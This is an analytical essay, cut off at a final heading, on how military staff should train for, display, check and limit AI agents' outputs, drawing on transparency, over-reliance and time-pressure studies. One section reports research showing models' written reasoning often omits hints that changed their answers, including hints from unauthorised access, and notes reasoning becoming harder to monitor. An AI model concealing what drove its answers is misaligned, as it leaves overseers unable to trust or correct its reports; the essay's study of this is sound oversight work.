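In May 2026 the US Air Force's senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said the service was preparing to give every airman a baseline of "AI literacy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*. The service had not announced a start date. Wolfe wants airmen to use AI in their everyday jobs, including for purposes nobody has worked out yet.

Units will need training on each agent they use, in addition to any general course. A general course can explain why a language model invents facts or why a rare target produces false alarms, but it can't teach an analyst that a particular agent confuses harvesters with armoured vehicles. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is a poor measure of success, since a soldier who follows the agent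 almost blindly may feel comfortable too.

There is little evidence that short courses change behaviour. The West Point comparison included no training. In the drone experiment, slides and brief practice warned people about the agent's weaknesses. This changed one trust rating but did not help people deal with the agent's failures. A practice mission that gave people a better working habit did help, but the researchers followed them only for the rest of the session.

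The Air Force could learn more from its plan by choosing at random which units take the course first, then giving all units the same exercise with planted errors before the rest start the course. Holding the exercise a few months after the first units finish would also show whether the effect lasts.

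## Making the agent show its workings

Training teaches analysts which kinds of output to doubt, but if an agent gives only an answer, they can judge that particular output only by how plausible it seems. An agent's workings are the sources, intermediate steps, confidence, assumptions and rejected alternatives it shows with its answer. Developers often combine these into one block of text and call it an explanation, but each exposes a different kind of mistake.

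### What each part of the workings can expose

Sources let a reader catch errors of fact. If the agent names a document and quotes the line it used, the reader can check whether the document is out of date or describes a different bridge from the one in question. The reader may also find that the document doesn't exist, because language models sometimes invent sources.

When an agent shows its intermediate steps, people can spot slips in arithmetic and logic. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a quiz tournament for teams of people and AI agents, described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine on the periodic table. An agent explained the right method but got the sum wrong and answered carbon, with 93 percent confidence. Anyone who followed its steps could correct the answer to nitrogen.

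An agent's stated confidence, if accurate, helps a reader decide which outputs to examine first, but it doesn't identify particular mistakes. It may still look wrong next to the rest of the workings, for example when the agent gives 99 percent confidence to a claim supported only by one old report.

An agent should list its assumptions and rejected alternatives so that a reader can catch its mistakes about the situation. An agent can reason correctly from its reports and still recommend a road that the commander wants kept clear, because nobody told it about the restriction. A reader who sees "no restrictions on the northern road" among the assumptions can correct that at once. The rejected alternatives show whether the agent considered the option the reader would have chosen, and what drawbacks that option would have.

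### A route recommendation with and without workings

In an invented example, a brigade asks a planning agent for a convoy route on 19 March. The agent recommends the northern route over the river bridge and gives a journey time of 124 minutes and a confidence of 90 percent.

The logistics officer can accept this recommendation or plan the route again, which takes 40 minutes. Nothing in the answer helps the officer choose. The same recommendation with its workings shown might look like this.

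| Part of the workings | What the agent shows |
|---|---|
| Sources | Bridge open and able to carry 40 tonnes: engineers' report, 3 March. Heaviest truck 38 tonnes: loading list, 19 March. Southern road clear: drone imagery, 19 March |
| Steps | 62 km at 30 km/h takes 124 minutes |
| Assumptions | The bridge is still as the engineers found it |
| Rejected alternative | Southern route: 84 km, 168 minutes, rejected as slower |
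| Confidence | 90 percent, if the assumptions hold |

The officer remembers that the river flooded on 11 March. The bridge report is 16 days old and predates the flood, so it is not evidence that the bridge is still standing. The arithmetic is correct and the trucks are light enough for the bridge, but the confidence figure doesn't help because the agent calculated it on the assumption that the bridge is still there.

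A call to the engineers or a drone flight over the river would settle the question.

If nobody can check the bridge in time, the rejected alternative becomes useful. The southern route takes 44 minutes longer. The bridge is 40 km along the northern route, so a convoy that finds it closed will waste 160 minutes driving there and back before it starts south. The northern route is faster on average only if the chance that the bridge is closed is below 44 ÷ (44 + 160), or about 22 percent. An officer who has seen that river in flood might well put the chance higher. The calculation leaves out the danger of turning a column of trucks round on a narrow road, which would lower the threshold.

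### The Army's transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a US Army Research Laboratory model for deciding what an agent should display. It adapts Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which divides a person's grasp of events into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The model applies the same division to what an operator needs to know about an agent.

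At Level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 adds the consequences the agent expects, the chance of success and any uncertainty about them. For the convoy, Level 1 would show the northern route, Level 2 its shorter distance and the bridge's weight limit, and Level 3 the arrival time with the 90 percent figure.

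Chen and colleagues suggest that a display doesn't always need all three, because an operator in a hurry might decide well enough from the proposed action and the expected outcome alone. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the research for Australia's defence department in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

The model is meant to calibrate trust, and Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't expect trust to rise with transparency. Someone who sees more of how an unreliable agent works should trust it less. They judge a display by whether operators accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. They also list an outcome that experiments with only two options can't record, where the operator rejects a wrong recommendation but chooses another wrong option. For the logistics officer, this would mean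 avoiding the bridge but sending the convoy down a mined road.

The definitions of the model's levels don't mention where a fact came from or how old it is, and both matter for checking. A display could cover all three levels by giving the convoy's route, the reasons for it and the predicted arrival time, and still not show that the bridge report was 16 days old.

### What operators did with the extra information

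The best-known experiment on the model is Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions. For each one, an agent recommended a plan and offered a second as a fallback. In three out of eight missions, the fallback was better because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants could work this out from intelligence messages they received.

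Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans, and the second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and sensor coverage of the vehicles it had chosen. The third also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the plain one. The other figures here are derived from those.

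| Display | Accepted a right recommendation | Rejected a wrong one | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the agent's plans did little better than if they had always taken the recommended one, which would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. Showing them the agent's reasons made them better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Marking the uncertainty raised the rate at which they rejected bad advice by 14 percentage points, but made almost no difference to how often they accepted good advice. Neither workload nor response time increased.

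Two features of the experiment favored showing the agent's workings. Participants had the facts that the agent lacked, so seeing its reasons could show them what it had missed. The supporting information on the display was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas a language model's supporting information may be inaccurate.

Another Army experiment complicates the convoy example, because it tested a similar setup and found that showing a report's age could do harm. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. An agent recommended detours and was right 66 percent of the time. One group saw only the recommended change of route. A second also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how long ago the report had come in.

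People who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. According to Bhaskara, people who also saw the age of the report accepted more wrong detours than those who saw only the reason, with no clear difference from those who saw no reason. They also gave the agent the highest trust scores, while the group that saw only the reason made the fewest of these mistakes and gave it the lowest.

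Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog doesn't show whether the fog has lifted, and people who couldn't interpret the report's age seem to have relied on the agent's advice instead. The officer in the convoy example can interpret the age of the bridge report only because they know about the flood. Displays should therefore show a report's date alongside information that helps people interpret it, such as later events at the same place or a rule for how long that type of report stays valid.

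In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave people information about the proposed detour. This time the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency. People who can see the situation for themselves may need the agent's account less.

Across the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, which include these, showing the agent's reasons tended to help, but the results of showing more than reasons were inconsistent. In one study, predicted outcomes improved people's understanding of a robot that accompanied a squad, but the improvement was no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. In another, which used a route-planning task, participants who saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw only reasons.

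Later work hasn't added much evidence. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 controlled experiments across all safety-critical fields. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, from the University of Western Australia, reports that greater transparency improved people's use of automation in its researchers' earlier studies, with an effect size of d = 0.43. The average rose by a little under half the typical spread between scores, which is useful but would still leave plenty of errors.

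Displays are hard to compare across studies because every laboratory builds its own task and display. With Army funding, Bobko, Hirshfield, Eloy and colleagues (2022) built a testbed in which researchers can configure the agent's transparency and reliability. Their first study supported the idea that transparency leads to calibrated trust, and people who saw more of the agent's workings reported lower workload and more positive feelings. The feelings are weak evidence, given how Wright's third group rated its agent. The testbed may prove more valuable than these first results if other researchers use it to compare displays on the same task.

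### Confidence that changes from case to case

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) examines whether pilots do better when a decision aid shows a confidence figure that changes during the flight than when they get one overall reliability figure. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Icing is a good test of trust because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses.

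Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its confidence, updated continually. The pilots who saw these updates had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth.

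The result supports showing confidence case by case, at least to experts who can see within seconds whether the aircraft is responding. An officer who sends a convoy north doesn't get that feedback until the trucks reach the river. If the aid's confidence is poorly calibrated, a continually updated display will mislead people more often.

### How explanations can sell a wrong answer

The strongest evidence against showing workings comes from outside the armed forces. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. People did better with the adviser than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the adviser's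 answer, whether it was right or wrong.

This isn't surprising, because such an explanation gives reasons for an answer the system has already reached, and a system can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer too. A reader who can't judge those reasons independently can't use them to tell whether the answer is right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, since people could check the answer about as easily without one. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route simple to check. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer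 paid more.

Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't let them do so.

In the convoy example, suppose the officer sees a 10 percent chance that the northern route leads to a closed bridge. The expected loss is 10 percent of 160 minutes, or 16 minutes. If a minute of the officer's time is worth a minute of the convoy's, spending 40 minutes replanning the route makes no sense. Accepting the bare answer would be reasonable, even though it would look like automation bias from outside. If the agent gives its sources and their dates, the officer can check the answer with a five-minute call, which is worth making.

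This reply explains Bansal and colleagues' result without refuting it, and limits it to workings that people can't easily check. For example, a paragraph on why the northern route suits the commander's intent would take almost as long to assess as to write, and it may mainly make the recommendation sound well thought out.

### Tests with language models

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have since tested the parts of an explanation separately and come close to settling which ones help. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and given a judgement with a confidence level. Separate groups of about 72 online workers saw different parts of this output.

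The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It judged 60 percent of them correctly, fewer than people did when working alone.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgements | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
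| The same, with reasoning, judgements and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved people's accuracy when the AI was right without harming it when the AI was wrong. The small gain when the AI was wrong could be chance. Reasoning and judgements persuaded people more strongly whether the AI was right or wrong, so the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. Every display carried warnings that the information could mislead, but these didn't prevent the over-reliance.

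Evidence may be safer because it can be sound even when the conclusion is wrong. For example, a fact-checker can find the right web page but misread it. Participants in this experiment also knew that the quotations were genuine, because the software guaranteed that each came word for word from its source. Any military display that quotes documents should run the same automatic check, which is simple to build.

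This result applies only to the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues found that a different display worked best on the full set of sentences, where the AI was right 88 percent of the time. The benefit also didn't last. With practice, the pool of workers improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent accuracy on the full set without help. By then the evidence no longer helped them on the doubtful sentences, and the full display made them less accurate than no display at all. A unit that tests a display on new analysts should therefore test it again once they have some experience.

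Experts with something at stake also benefit from specific evidence. In the quiz tournament, 23 experienced players worked with 16 agents built on language models. Each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. But when people and agents disagreed, which is when teams most needed guidance, choosing by the agents' stated confidence was right about as often as chance.

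Gor and colleagues also found that correct answers tended to come with coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question, but people gave more weight to explanations that resembled the question on the surface or contained quotations. A quotation therefore raises trust even if nobody opens the source, and an agent that cites freely could become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The display has to make the source easy to open, and supervisors should check whether analysts open it.

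Agreement also misled the teams. When one of the two agents repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. A staff that asks two agents for a route and gets the same answer from both should check whether they relied on the same bridge report.

### Why written reasoning may not explain the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at length. This text may not be a record of how the model reached its conclusion, although it reads like one.

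A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment is the result of billions of calculations that nobody sees. The written reasoning feeds back into those calculations, so it often affects the answer. But the model can arrive at an answer, or lean towards one, through calculations that don't appear in the text. Training mostly rewards models for correct answers and for responses that people like, and a model can produce both without writing down everything that influenced it.

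*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, which a supervisor would particularly want to know, the rates were 41 and 19 percent respectively.

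Officers give hints like these without meaning to. If an officer asks an agent to confirm that the northern route is best, the wording may influence the recommendation, even though the agent's written reasoning cites only the distance and the weight limit. The officer would then mistake the reply for an independent second opinion when it partly repeated their own view. Asking for the best route without naming a favourite avoids this problem and has no drawback.

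The hint experiments may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a simple hint without any working, so the hint need not appear in the text. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint to benefit from it, the working almost always appeared in the text. Written reasoning is therefore more revealing on long calculations than on quick judgements such as whether a vehicle looks military.

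Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones don't necessarily reveal more. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, is harder to monitor. Many commercial products also show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text, and the summary can leave out more.

A reader can test narrated reasoning for consistency by checking that the sums are right, that each step follows from the last and that the conclusion matches the argument. A quiz player could have corrected carbon to nitrogen this way. But an account can pass all these checks and still leave out what actually decided the answer, and rereading it will not reveal the omission.

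The truth of cited evidence doesn't depend on whether the model describes its own reasoning accurately. The logistics officer can find out whether the engineers inspected the bridge on 3 March and whether it is open now, without knowing what really led the agent to recommend the northern route.

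## Checking the agent's outputs in use

The logistics officer needed one five-minute call to the engineers to check the doubtful bridge. A brigade that uses agents all day may receive hundreds of outputs, and its staff can't make a call about each one. They have to decide which outputs to check and what counts as a check.

### Whether checking contradicts trust

Some people object that "trust but verify" contradicts itself, because a commander who trusted the agent would have no reason to check its work.

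The usual reply is that trust determines which outputs people check, how much, and how often. An officer might recalculate every fuel estimate from a new clerk but only one in ten from a clerk with a good record. The officer's trust in the second clerk shows in the nine estimates the officer doesn't recalculate. The officer might still check everything that clerk writes about ammunition. The objection has some force between people, because checking can offend a colleague, but people don't need to worry about offending an agent.

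Checking an agent's outputs is compatible with trusting it only if some outputs go unchecked. By Lee and See's definition, trust requires vulnerability, and an officer who replans every route before acting isn't vulnerable to the agent's mistakes. That officer neither trusts the agent nor relies on it, and gains very little from having it.

The reply also assumes that people choose how much to check. A staff that has time to check only a quarter of the agent's outputs has not decided to trust the rest. If orders require staff to check every strike recommendation, the amount of checking doesn't show how much they trust the agent. If a crew has no second source, or no time to consult one, it cannot follow the instruction to verify and can only trust the agent or ignore it.

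### When a check pays

A check is worth making when it prevents more expected loss than it causes. Let p be the agent's error rate, d the chance that the check catches an error, L the loss from acting on an error, and c the loss from making the check. Without a check, the expected loss on each output is p × L. With one, it is c + p × (1 − d) × L, because every check adds c and any error it misses still causes L. The second figure is lower than the first when p × d × L > c.

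Suppose 2 percent of a planning agent's outputs are wrong, a check catches 80 percent of the errors, and acting on an error causes 500 minutes of rework for the staff. The check prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 minutes of rework per output, so it is worth making if it takes 5 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, the check prevents only 4 minutes of rework, which is less time than it takes. A 5-minute check saves time overall only when the error rate is above 1.25 percent.

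The error rate in this rule has to be the rate for the kind of output being checked. Where 2 percent of vehicles are military, the invented imagery agent's "military" labels are wrong 72 percent of the time, so they are almost always worth checking. Its "civilian" labels are wrong about 0.1 percent of the time, so a one-minute check is worthwhile only if missing a launcher is worse than losing about 20 hours of staff time. It probably is, but checking all 9,320 vehicles labeled "civilian" would take 155 hours.

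The simple rule also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct output. If the checker rejects 5 percent of the planning agent's correct outputs, and each rejection wastes 100 minutes, that adds an average of 4.9 minutes to the 5-minute check. The total of 9.9 minutes is more than the 8 minutes the check saves.

### Why checking fades as agents improve

People who follow this rule will check less as the agent gets better, and for a while more errors will get through. An agent with a 2 percent error rate makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. The staff check everything, catch 16 of the mistakes and act on the other four. When the rate falls to 1 percent, checking takes more time than it saves, so the staff stop checking and act on all ten mistakes, up from four. Even so, the total time spent on checking and lost to errors falls from 7 minutes per output to 5.

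In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Anthony Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to it. In this example, the argument holds only within a certain range. Once the error rate is below 0.4 percent, the unchecked agent causes fewer mistakes than the agent with a 2 percent error rate did when every output was checked.

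A staff that stops checking the agent's outputs also can no longer tell if the agent has become worse. It justified stopping with an error rate measured earlier, and it is no longer collecting the data needed to update that rate.

For lethal or irreversible acts, a fixed requirement to check the agent's output is better than a rule that relaxes as the agent improves. Nobody can sensibly express a death in staff minutes, but even if a wrong act is counted as a loss of a million minutes, a 5-minute check that catches 80 percent of errors is worth doing unless the error rate is below one in 160,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 480,000 test cases without a mistake. A fixed requirement also prevents people in a hurry from using a convenient estimate of the error rate to justify skipping the check.

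US rules don't clearly set such a requirement. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from a group campaigning for tighter rules, argues that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from engaging people without real human control. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the phrase does not specify how much time a person must have or what evidence they must see.

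The directive may soon change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". Michael expects the rules on autonomy to change more often than in the past. One of his examples is a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He has a point that a person could hardly check each of those engagements, so commanders would have to do the checking beforehand by fixing where, when and against what the interceptor may act.

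### More outputs than the staff can check

Even when every check is worthwhile, a staff may not have time to do them all. Suppose a brigade's agents produce 600 outputs a day and each check takes 5 minutes. Checking everything would take 50 hours. A team with 12 hours to spare can check 144 outputs, or 24 percent.

The team can use those 144 checks on the outputs most likely to be wrong, on a random sample, or on a mixture of the two. Suppose 12 of the 600 outputs are wrong. The 100 outputs most likely to be wrong contain eight of the errors, the next 44 contain one, and the remaining 456 contain three. As before, a check of a wrong output catches the error 80 percent of the time.

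| Outputs checked | Errors caught per day, on average | What the team learns about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The 144 riskiest | 7.2 | Nothing |
| 144 at random | 2.3 | The error rate across all 600 |
| The 100 riskiest and 44 at random from the other 500 | 6.7 | The error rate among the 500, after some days |

Checking by risk catches three times as many errors as checking at random. But the team can rank outputs only by warning signs it already knows, such as low confidence, old sources or unfamiliar terrain. If the imagery agent labels a combine harvester "military" with 99 percent confidence, ranking by confidence puts that label near the bottom, and the team may never learn that the agent mistakes harvesters for military vehicles. A random sample gives every output a chance of being checked, including those with no known warning signs.

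The mixture catches half an error fewer per day in exchange for that protection. One day of 44 clean checks is weak evidence, since the error rate among the other 500 could still be nearly 7 percent. After five such days the team has 220 clean checks, and the upper limit falls to about 1.4 percent.

If the team chooses all 144 outputs to check at random and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below about 2 percent. A 2 percent error rate would still mean 12 errors a day in 600 outputs, the same number as in the example. The limit also assumes that the team catches every error in the outputs it checks. If it catches only 80 percent of them, the limit rises to about 2.6 percent.

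Software could help with the ranking. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes an indicator that marks whether to trust each opinion in a team, human or AI. An algorithm learns from past decisions which answer tends to earn the highest reward in a given situation. Before the team decides, the algorithm estimates the best answer, and the indicator flags every opinion that differs. On data from three earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions, following the indicator would have raised rewards by 10 to 38 percent.

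Henrique and Santos have not yet tested the indicator on people making live decisions. It has to learn from outcomes, so if the agent labels a launcher "civilian" and nobody discovers the mistake, the indicator could count the label as correct. The staff would also need to know the indicator's own error rate.

### Checks that repeat the same mistake

A second check adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two people review a route independently and each misses 20 percent of errors. Only 4 percent of errors will get past both. But if both rely on the same engineers' report of 3 March, and the bridge on the route fell on 11 March, both will approve the route however carefully they read the report.

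If a second AI model checks the first by reading the same report, it may catch an arithmetic error, but it will repeat whatever the report gets wrong. The two models may also have been trained on much of the same data and so make the same mistakes even when they read different reports.

A check may not be worth making if the reviewer relies on the same sources as the agent. Suppose half of the planning agent's errors come from bad sources and half from bad reasoning. A reviewer who uses the same sources catches 80 percent of the reasoning errors but none of the source errors, so the chance of catching an error falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With an error rate of 2 percent, the check now saves 4 minutes on average and takes 5. A phone call that catches both kinds of error would be worth more than a careful second reading, even if the call took longer.

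A staff can judge whether a check is independent by asking what could make both the output and the check wrong. For the bridge, a drone flight over the river and a call to a unit on the bank are both independent, because neither relies on the old report. For a vehicle label, a radar track is a better check than a second look at the same blurred photograph.

Advice from a single agent can also make a group's members less independent. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people wearing virtual reality headsets watched from a simulated drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. A coloured marker showed an AI assistant's opinion. One version of the assistant was faster but less accurate than the other. When the assistant was right, people averaged 87 percent accuracy with the fast version and 90 percent with the slow one. When it was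 wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2 percent with the fast version and 61.1 percent with the slow one.

The researchers then combined people's answers to simulate teams, weighting each answer by response time. Teams of eight reached only 74.1 percent when the fast assistant was wrong, compared with 100 percent when the slow one was wrong. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to people following the same instant advice and therefore making the same mistakes.

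That is probably part of the cause, but a simple vote among people who are right half the time is right about half the time, however independent they are. The fast assistant's teams started with worse individual answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from shared errors. The two assistants differed in accuracy as well as speed, and no real team took part. Even so, if eight analysts all saw the agent's label first, a commander shouldn't count their answers as eight independent opinions.

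### Getting people to think before they accept

Baker and colleagues suggest that the slow assistant did less harm because people had already formed a view by the time its advice arrived. Designers can produce the same effect deliberately with cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a person who is about to accept an answer without thinking. Doctors have long used similar methods, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

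Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. One made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, another made them ask for the AI's advice, and the third made them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, but people tended to trust and like a design less the better they performed with it. A unit that chooses software by asking analysts which version they prefer could therefore choose the one they perform worse with.

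The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, which limits what a unit can expect from the designs. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. According to the article, Buçinca and colleagues recruited about 200 people through a crowdworking website, so their experiment is a modest test of what soldiers would do.

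Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This matters for military use because judging whether someone is dangerous resembles headquarters work more than most laboratory puzzles do.

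*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a gentler design, which shows people only part of an explanation so that they have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that showing the complete solution worked even better. People can quickly check a given answer in both tasks, so hiding part of the solution probably had little benefit.

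Asking analysts to answer first would cancel much of the imagery agent's benefit, because they would have to label all 10,000 vehicles by hand before seeing the agent's labels. A unit could instead have analysts answer first only in its random checks. The software would show the analyst 44 images a day without the agent's labels, record the analyst's answers, and then compare them with the agent's. The analyst would judge the images independently of the agent, and the unit could use the record to see how often each was right when they disagreed, provided someone settled the disagreements with a third source.

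### Limits that work without anyone's attention

Automatic limits can catch some errors without a person. An automatic limit is a rule, separate from the agent, that blocks actions outside set bounds. It might keep a drone inside an area on the map, reject a route that sends a 38-tonne truck over a 30-tonne bridge, or stop an agent from sending messages outside its own unit.

Automatic limits take so little staff time per output that they stay worthwhile even when an agent improves. Suppose a limit takes an average of one second of staff time per output and catches only a tenth of errors. If acting on an error loses 500 minutes, as before, the limit saves more time than it takes unless the error rate is below about one in 3,000. It also works as well at the end of a night shift as at the start.

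In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Ryan Tseng, president of the military drone company Shield AI, makes a related recommendation to separate an aircraft's flight controls and other critical systems from its language models and complex autonomy, so that a strange decision by the AI can't affect them. Shield AI sells such systems, and Tseng's argument rests on engineering logic; the article cites no trial to support it. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, by contrast, is an automatic limit with a record in service.

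People switch off a limit that interferes too often, as F-16 pilots did with earlier warning systems. A planning staff would do the same with a limit that blocked one in three good routes.

Enforcing a limit also requires data that don't come from the agent. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, a drone may calculate that it is inside its permitted area when it is well outside, and a boundary that uses the same signal won't stop it. A limit can prevent only behavior that someone could describe in advance. For example, a geographic boundary won't stop an agent from misidentifying a school bus as a military vehicle within the permitted area.

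### What time pressure does

People have to make the remaining checks, often in a hurry. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school tested how people use a chatbot's advice, including under a time limit. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total and gave each person seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

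People could freely consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0 percent right when its answers were correct and 31.5 percent when they were wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time.

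Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but keeps control of the reasoning. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0 percent against 65.3 percent), although about half its advice was wrong. Their confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong answers.

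The 79.8 percent figure overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by themselves, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the chatbot would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did, and it is still substantial.

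In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed a right answer after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Frequent users: right when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
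| Frequent users: right when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People with a time limit consulted the chatbot about as often, and followed its wrong answers about as often, as people with unlimited time did. Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to make people rely on the chatbot more. The limit made people less accurate in every condition, partly because the researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

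People in a hurry can benefit from following even a chatbot that is often wrong. On these figures, a frequent user with no time limit does better than an unaided person if the chatbot is right more than about 44 percent of the time. With a 30-second limit, the threshold falls to about 35 percent because the unaided person does much worse. The comparison is rough because the frequent users chose to use the chatbot often. But it suggests that a rushed officer who accepts an agent's answer may be making a reasonable choice, and that the fault lies with whoever planned to rely on the officer to check it.

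The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback could help people resist the chatbot's wrong answers. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so the improvement didn't come from general suspicion. But when the chatbot was wrong, they answered correctly only 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent without the chatbot.

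A headquarters could give officers quick feedback on planted errors and, by the next day, on the random checks, but it can't tell them within seconds whether a convoy route was right. Shaw and Nave tested feedback together with payment, so their experiment can't show whether feedback alone would have worked.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recommends prompts that encourage people to pause and verify an answer before accepting it, but the experiments it draws on did not test such prompts. The experiments also used a chatbot that was wrong about half the time and puzzles that anyone can check with a little arithmetic. Soldiers with a better agent and more at stake might check its answers more or less often.

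### Approval without time to judge

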